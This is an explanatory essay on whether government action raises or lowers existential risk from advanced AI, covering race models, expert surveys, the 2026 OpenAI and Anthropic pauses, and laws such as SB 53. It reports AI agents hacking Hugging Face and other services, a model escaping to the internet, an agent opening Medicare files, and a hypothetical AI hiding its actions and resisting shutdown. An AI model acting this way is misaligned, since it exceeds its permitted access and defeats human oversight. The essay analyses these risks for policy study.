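# Does government action reduce or increase existential risk from advanced AI?

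## What the question asks and how to compare the answers

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who take this risk seriously disagree about whether governments reduce it. Some think only a state can restrain companies that compete to build ever more capable systems. Others expect state involvement to misdirect safety work, drive development abroad, provoke rivalry between countries or give a few people lasting power. Two people can agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about whether a given law or public programme increases or reduces it.

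Existential risk includes extinction and any other outcome that would permanently close off most of what people might otherwise do with the future, such as a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if it came to power without bloodshed. A pandemic that killed tens of millions but left societies able to recover does not count. Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds human experts across most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. A system that can do AI research can help build its own successor, which would give people less time to notice and correct a mistake. Surveys often use a stricter definition of advanced AI. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, for example, defines "high-level machine intelligence" as existing once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A frontier developer is a company or state project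 that trains the most capable systems of its time. State action is anything a government does that changes how AI is developed, from passing a law to buying a product.

### Four routes to catastrophe

Most of the public argument concerns loss of control, in which an AI system acting with little supervision pursues the goal its developer gave it in ways the developer did not approve and perhaps did not foresee. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gives an example from the summer of 2026, when some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. That incident was a long way from extinction, but the fear is that a far more capable system could hide what it was doing, gather money and computing power, and stop people from switching it off.

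People disagree about how it would then kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines such a system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that the attempt would more likely fail, because one step done out of order or at the wrong temperature ruins the whole process. His objection is strongest for present systems and weaker for a system that outperforms expert virologists, although experts often fail in the laboratory too.

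In deliberate misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants. A group might use AI to design a pathogen or to attack the computers that run power and water supplies. Xing's objection applies here too, because even with a good design, someone still has to produce and release the pathogen.

War between states is a third possibility. AI could give armed forces weapons that act faster than commanders can follow. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses a definition from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside that includes automated warfare in which accidents escalate out of control. A government might also attack first if it believed a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

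The last route is a permanent concentration of power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, relay the argument that this check weakens as AI takes over the work, because a strike or mutiny doesn't threaten a ruler who can do without the people taking part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Authoritarian governments do fall, however, and the forecast does not cover whether the change would be permanent.

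Governments can do much more about some of these routes than others. Limits on who may use a model can reduce misuse, but they do little about a system that escapes from its own developer. States also fight wars, and a state is one of the most likely places for a permanent dictatorship to arise. Strengthening a government can therefore reduce one danger while increasing another.

### Five roles for the state

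Governments affect AI development in at least five roles, and one government often fills several at once.

- Rule-maker: on June 12, 2026 the US government, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- Tester and funder: the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models, launched a grant programme in 2025 for research on keeping AI systems under control.
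- Customer: in July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Owner: in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.
- Treaty partner: in February 2025 Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

The examples of ownership and treaty-making are mild. A state project to build advanced AI would go much further than owning a share in a chipmaker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise goes much further than the Council of Europe's convention, proposing to halt the race towards AI far beyond human ability through coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

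The debate over which of these roles governments should take predates the current AI industry. LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early debate, summarises the proposals on its regulation page. McGinnis (2010) argued that governments should fund research into safe systems rather than try to regulate the development of human-level AI. He thought that regulation would have to be global to work, that nations might race each other rather than agree, and that enforcement was hopeless because AI research could go on in a garage, whereas a nuclear weapon needs large, visible infrastructure. Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) preferred oversight. They proposed review boards for research that might lead to human-level AI, similar to the university boards that examine medical and social research on human subjects before it starts.

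McGinnis's argument that AI could be developed in a garage is weaker now, because training a frontier model takes data centres full of specialised chips, which a government can find. Scherer (2015), cited in the same summary, had already argued that the growing role of large corporations and government bodies made AI easier to regulate than McGinnis supposed. The worry about evasion has held up better. Kaushal and Nolan (2015) pointed out that a rule gives a speed advantage to any project willing to break it, and they also proposed public funding, possibly in the form of an "AI Manhattan Project". Goertzel and Pitt (2012) warned that governments might not act until some striking achievement convinced them, and that arms-control talks could then take longer than the remaining technical work.

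By 2023 the argument had reached national legislatures. Hundreds of researchers and public figures had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, urged Congress to address the largest dangers first, but conceded that there was "a dearth of mature ideas" for limiting them.

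### Helps or harms, compared with what?

Anyone who claims that a state action reduces existential risk is comparing two futures, one with the action and one without it. The future without it, called the baseline, will differ from the present because companies will keep changing their own safety practices, other governments will pass laws or start projects, and the same government may use the money and attention it has saved for something else.

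The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Those who expected a later date argued that companies' voluntary restraint would take the place of state action. If they are right, a law requiring the same restraint adds little, but it achieves a great deal if competition would otherwise have eroded that restraint, as models of racing developers predict.

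As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that without a state project to build advanced AI, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control and a 2% chance of a permanent dictatorship. A state project halves the risk from loss of control, perhaps because its managers have no competitor to beat and can test for longer. But it also concentrates control over the technology, which raises the chance of a dictatorship by an amount that depends on the checks on the people in charge.

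| Scenario (invented numbers) | Loss of control | Permanent dictatorship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state project | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| State project with strong checks | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| State project with weak checks | 5% | 8% | 13% |

With strong checks the project lowers the total by two points, and with weak checks it raises the total by one. The break-even point is a 7% chance of dictatorship, because the project takes five points off the danger from loss of control and can add five points elsewhere before the benefit is gone. Two people who agree completely about the technical gains can thus reach opposite verdicts, one trusting courts and legislatures to supervise the project and the other not. (Adding the percentages assumes that only one of the two catastrophes can happen. If they are independent, the totals become 11.8%, 9.8% and 12.6%, and the order stays the same.)

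A different baseline can reverse the verdict on the same project. Suppose that without the project, legislators would have passed a safety law that cut the risk from loss of control to 6% and left the risk of dictatorship at 2%. The total risk without the project would then be 8%, so even the well-supervised version, at 10%, would increase the risk. Suppose instead that a rival government would have built its own system first, with a total risk of 16%. Then even the poorly supervised version, at 13%, would reduce the risk. Arguments over state action are often about which of these alternatives is realistic, and the people involved do not always say which one they are assuming.

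The table's totals also depend on a value judgement, that a permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction. Someone who thought it half as bad would count the world without the project as 11 and the project with weak checks as 9, and so would favour the project on the same forecasts that lead people who think the two equally bad to reject it.

Few real estimates separate the two futures. The closest come from Saeri and colleagues, who in late 2025 asked 272 experts to rate AI risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", both make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. From the first scenario to the second, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 18% to 11% for centralisation of power. The experts evidently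 thought that deliberate effort would reduce both dangers, whereas in the invented example one falls and the other rises. But the second scenario assumed sensible efforts by everyone, so the survey could not show the side effects of a badly designed law or a state project. The researchers also acknowledge that the scenario's short description left each expert to imagine a different set of policies. Finally, the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a threshold far below existential risk.

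### How far the estimates diverge

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016. Its latest report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

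The median had been 5% a year earlier. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of 1,321 answers in that earlier round ran from 0% to 70%. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

The 2024 sample has weaknesses. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received replies from about one in ten. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer but small poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 30.4%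 found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. A "major risk" could mean many things, so these figures can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

Professional forecasters tend to give lower figures than AI researchers. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This definition includes disasters short of extinction but excludes a bloodless dictatorship, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts. The fivefold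 gap between the two scenarios is more useful here, because many government actions work by changing the pace of AI progress. Forecasters on both sides attributed the gap to fast progress leaving society less time to adapt.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, the co-author of the review-board proposal. Some of the figures come from Wikipedia and from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop frontier development. The people listed also did not all answer the same question. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave his 10–25% as the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction.

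Some of these numbers include a forecast of what governments will do. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) repeats a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the danger at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also says that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade and attached no such condition. The figures alone don't show whether the two men disagree about the technology or Hubinger expects governments to step in.

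Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to estimating the risk at all. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, and she does not think that predictions of doom meet that test. There is no record of past extinctions to check a figure of 10% against, and agreement between sources can mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models and found that their answers clustered around 10%, most likely because the models had learned from what people had already written. The estimates show how worried well-informed people are, but they are weak inputs to a calculation like the one in the table, because a two-point difference between policies is small compared with a range of 0% to 70%.

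Concern also does not lead to agreement on policy. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts asked its respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the following five years. Of them, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower one, and 29% chose no change.

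## Why competing developers may go too fast without a common rule

The main economic argument for state action is that developers may all prefer to go slower, but each would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. If one developer spends six extra months testing its system, a rival may reach advanced AI first and take most of the market. If every developer had to spend the same six months, none would fall behind. A government can impose such a rule, while companies that rely on each other's promises may not be able to maintain one. Researchers have built mathematical models of the race between developers since 2013, and a recent one estimates how much danger the race adds.

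### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

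Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to the team, so the extra chance is worth εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins, the chance that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

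When enmity between teams and the importance of capability are both set to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, while five still produce a 60% chance. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But they found that adding teams makes the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Knowledge can also increase the risk, which rises from 50% to 67% in the first two-team example once each team learns its own capability.

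### Racing at an expected loss

A company has limited money, staff and computing power, so it cannot spend the same resources on both speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe is more likely once one of the firms reaches AGI.

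They also found that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching advanced AI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

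Suppose, using invented numbers, that four firms are already racing and create a 40% chance of catastrophe. A fifth firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the prize for winning is worth 150. If it stays out, its expected loss is 40. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 42%, but it has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe, so its expected loss falls to about 25. It therefore joins, although it would have been better off if none of the five had started.

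*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by a different method, treating the choice of when to deploy AI like an investor's choice of when to exercise an option. Under some conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", firms invest despite an expected loss. This contradicts the idea from nuclear deterrence that the threat of a large enough shared catastrophe makes everyone hold back. One remedy the paper proposes is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. It argues that liability could help prevent extinction, even though nobody would be left to sue, because smaller disasters and existential ones come from the same failures. A firm that fears paying for the smaller kind therefore has a reason to prevent both.

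According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but whether it increases or reduces the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With only a few competitors, extra resources can make the outcome safer because the firms put some of them into safety. A government that restricted everyone's computing power would therefore need to know whether its industry was above or below the critical number. The model also offers a self-interested reason why racing companies might ask for regulation, since a common constraint would relieve each of them of the pressure to cut safety.

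### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among several frontier developers, which it calls labs, over a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which produces stronger models. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, and each lab chooses only its share for capability research, which stays the same throughout the period.

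Going slower helps because safety knowledge takes time to build. In Gan's main calibration (the numbers he puts into the model), each month of safety research reduces all the danger still ahead by about 8%, and a year reduces it by almost two-thirds. But delay also means spending longer with a system that is already dangerous. Gan calls the net effect "the value of a month", or V.

He measures it by adding up the danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance. If V is 1%, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.01. Another month is worth most when the labs are going fast, and less as they slow down. Labs therefore slow down until another month is no longer worth what they would lose by waiting.

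Five more symbols are needed to work out that cost.

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses for each month it arrives later.
- B is what each lab is worth at the end if there is no catastrophe, whoever wins the race.
- π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner as a prize. If the prize is worth Π, then π = Π/(Π + NB).
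- κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of the prize. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ.

Suppose that N identical labs are equally far along and one considers waiting another month. Its system accounts for 1/N of the industry's danger, so waiting lowers the total hazard by V/N. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the waiting lab's payoff, so its expected payoff rises by the fraction V/N. Every other lab becomes safer by the same amount, but the waiting lab gets nothing for that. This benefit to others, which the lab doesn't count when deciding whether to wait, is the hazard externality.

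Waiting costs the lab the fraction r, because its payoff arrives a month later. It also costs the lab some of its chance of winning. Level labs each win with probability 1/N, and a month's delay lowers that probability by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying by the prize, Π, and dividing by the lab's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab waits only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition for a racing lab:

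V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule every lab waits the same month. The total hazard then falls by the full V, and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the only cost is the later payoff:

V ≥ r

In Gan's main case, three labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value, with a discount rate of 0.25% a month. κ, which sets how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning, is 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time. A racing lab will wait a month only if doing so lowers the hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, which is (3 × 0.25%) + (0.075 × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the same three labs would wait for a reduction of 0.25%, one thirty-third as much.

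### How much a common rule would change

The table gives the results for several arrangements.

| Arrangement in Gan's main case | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
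| Three labs, prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, a common rule without a deadline lowers the danger by 69 percentage points but adds more than four years of delay. If the delay is capped at one year, the rule still lowers the danger by 28 points, about two-fifths of the full gain. Merging two of the three racing labs lowers it by 22 points without any rule on speed. But a merger also concentrates control of the technology, and the model omits the danger of a permanent dictatorship.

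One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals only cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three labs. UChicago Harris describes a more hopeful result from the Bueno de Mesquita model, in which rivals respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small. His main case lies exactly on the boundary, so a small cut by one lab in that case has no effect on the others.

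Gan also finds that the race would end without a direct limit on speed if every lab immediately published all its findings about capability. The labs would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead by rushing. Each lab's research would also make every lab's system more dangerous, including its own, so each lab would take the whole hazard into account. The condition for waiting then becomes V ≥ r, just as under a common rule.

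Real publication falls short of this because delays give the publishing lab a temporary lead, labs can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever is published. Published findings would also help anyone who wanted to misuse AI, a risk outside the model, which covers only loss of control.

The choice of policy depends partly on whether the contest for the prize or the hazard externality does more to speed up the labs. Liability, for example, acts mainly on the externality. Gan can't separate the two cleanly because each makes the other worse. The contest accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if he removes it first, but only 39% if he removes the externality first. The average is 65%.

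### How far to trust the figures

All these results depend on inputs that nobody has measured. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed limits on risk. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research and chose the value of κ that makes them do so, so the 8.3% does not measure how real companies weigh danger. Gan also attributes to the commercial prize any haste that impatience and the hazard externality don't explain, even if labs actually hurry for another reason, perhaps because each believes it would be more careful than its rivals.

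Gan reruns the model with a 25% risk at full speed. A racing lab then waits a month only if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the reduction required under a common rule. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%. The race still adds most of the danger, but the rule now reduces the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The prize also matters less, explaining 44% of the gap on average.

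The fit fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes racing labs settle on the assumed 50%. A short takeoff concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month with a dangerous system adds more risk and delay is worth less. The labs still race, however. When Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, they put 95% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 79%, compared with about 8% under a common rule.

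The fit also fails when the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs beyond the assumed 50%, even without the prize. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the risk lower, at 10%. But that answer covered every way AI might develop, and someone who gives 10% overall could reasonably give more for a takeoff at full speed.

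The assumption that time makes AI safer matters most for policy. If safety research made no progress over time, V would be negative at every speed, and labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Someone who thinks researchers can make little progress on safety until they have more advanced systems to study has a reason to reject the 69-month result while accepting everything Gan says about competition.

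In the model, each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so by month 69 each has almost 3,000 times as much as at the start. This growth is why 0.06% of a lab's compute is enough to complete the takeoff. Investors might not fund the growth if the labs were barely allowed to improve their products, and the takeoff would then take even longer.

### Losses that fall outside the companies

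Gan's common rule is the one that would suit the labs best, and it ignores what everyone else stands to lose. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the size of that loss. US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average economic output per head (about $85,000).

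Across roughly 340 million Americans, this comes to $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion would lose $10 billion in expectation from the same 1% risk, less than 1/3,000 as much. The comparison leaves out people in other countries and everyone not yet born.

Jones then asks how much a society should spend to reduce the danger. In his main case, the risk of extinction within ten years is 1%, and spending could in principle remove half of it. Spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His calculation counts only people alive today. If he adds one future generation the size of the present population,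 the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output a year.

But large losses alone don't justify spending. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was low and the measures did little to reduce it. In his main case, the best amount falls to zero if spending is only one-fifth as effective as he assumed. Likewise, a government needs some reason to think that a law would reduce the danger, however many lives are at stake.

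Advanced AI also has benefits for people outside the companies. If it would cure diseases, people die while they wait for it, and Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers mortality. Gan leaves out both what customers gain and what the public could lose. A government that counted both might choose a slower or faster pace than the labs' own common rule. Even so, Jones thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

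### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers slowed down although no law required it. OpenAI was the first, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services. For the models it planned to release next, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

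According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen and test its research systems. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller ones went ahead. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it restarted the large run on August 28.

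A second pause followed in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes it to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian report from the time, links it instead to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It adds that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

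That pause ended too, on October 1, when OpenAI resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its new defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and cut off internet access during training. Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs.

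Anthropic's delay came later and was still in force in early December. On November 30 its head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and security work and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the lost time.

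Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors' demands and the fear of falling behind.

OpenAI's pauses show that companies can slow down without being forced to, at least for a while. They are also what one would expect from a company in a race. When OpenAI's agents break into other organisations' computers, the company risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a reason of its own to stop and repair the fault. The models predict that companies will take too little care over dangers that mainly harm others, and a pause after a break-in is weak evidence about how they handle those dangers.

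Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. But both companies' delays are short compared with the year-long delay that the weaker of Gan's two common rules would impose on every lab. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, and Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks.

The pauses also don't show what companies would do if governments stayed out altogether. Politicians were already pressing developers to slow down, and a company may restrain itself partly to avoid a stricter law. There was also pressure to keep going. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), when OpenAI described its first pause to reporters, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgent need to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company. He evidently did not expect everyone else to stop.

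### What a common rule would have to measure

People in both companies have since asked for limits that apply to everyone. Amodei wrote that only a law could make all developers comply. Pachocki proposed in November that all developers keep their models below the same capability limit until they can monitor them better, but no such agreement exists.

Gan's figures show why labs would find a voluntary promise hard to keep. He assumes that every lab obeys the common rule perfectly. In that case, another month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25%, and each of the three labs counts a third of that, about 0.08%. A lab that secretly arrived a month earlier would gain 2.75% of its expected payoff, including 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Labs are therefore most tempted to cheat when all the others are complying. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it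 doesn't limit speed.

A binding rule needs something an inspector can measure. One of Pachocki's suggestions is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that developers test their models on different data, so their scores are not comparable. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the score measured at the first stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures and agree on common testing methods.

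Gan's rule would limit the share of compute that goes to capability research, and that share is no easier to check. Labs also use the same chips to serve customers, and at the limit he calculates, an inspector would have to detect research using less than a thousandth of a company's compute.

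## Reporting laws, audits and limits on risk

The laws now in force cover simpler matters than research speed, such as whether a developer has published a safety plan and reports accidents. Stronger proposals would add outside auditors, and the strongest would set a legal limit on the risk a developer may create.

### Published safety plans

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model upon release. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. This last requirement is directly relevant to loss of control, because a system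 could become dangerous before any customer has access to it.

No official approves the plan, but a company that breaks its own plan or makes a false statement about the risks faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the state's attorney general sues. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. They may be the people most likely to expose a breach, since the law does not require outside inspections.

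The main weakness is that the company writes the standard it has to meet. A precise plan is easier for the attorney general to enforce than a vague one, so companies have a reason to keep their plans vague. A company may also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Publication makes it harder to drop a precaution quietly, but it doesn't stop any company from developing AI as fast as its rivals.

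New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows a similar approach, and Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft in June 2026 that would make safety plans a national requirement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. These harms are far smaller than human extinction, but as with liability, preventing smaller disasters may help prevent it.

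### Incident reports

Officials learn from incident reports what has already gone wrong. Under SB 53, a developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the same two deadlines for the federal draft. The European Union's deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act.

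| Rule | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

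A case from Australia shows how much the length of a reporting deadline can matter. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government found out on September 10. A 72-hour deadline, counted from discovery, would have required a report by September 3 at the latest. A 15-day deadline might have changed nothing, because if OpenAI made the discovery on or after August 26, it could have waited until September 10 and still complied.

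Neither deadline would have shortened the period from June to August when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. To shorten it, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and check the records promptly. A reporting duty on its own can discourage such monitoring, because companies can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

SB 53 would probably not have covered the case. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that opens confidential files has not necessarily done either. Even if the case had qualified, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to an office in California, which would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

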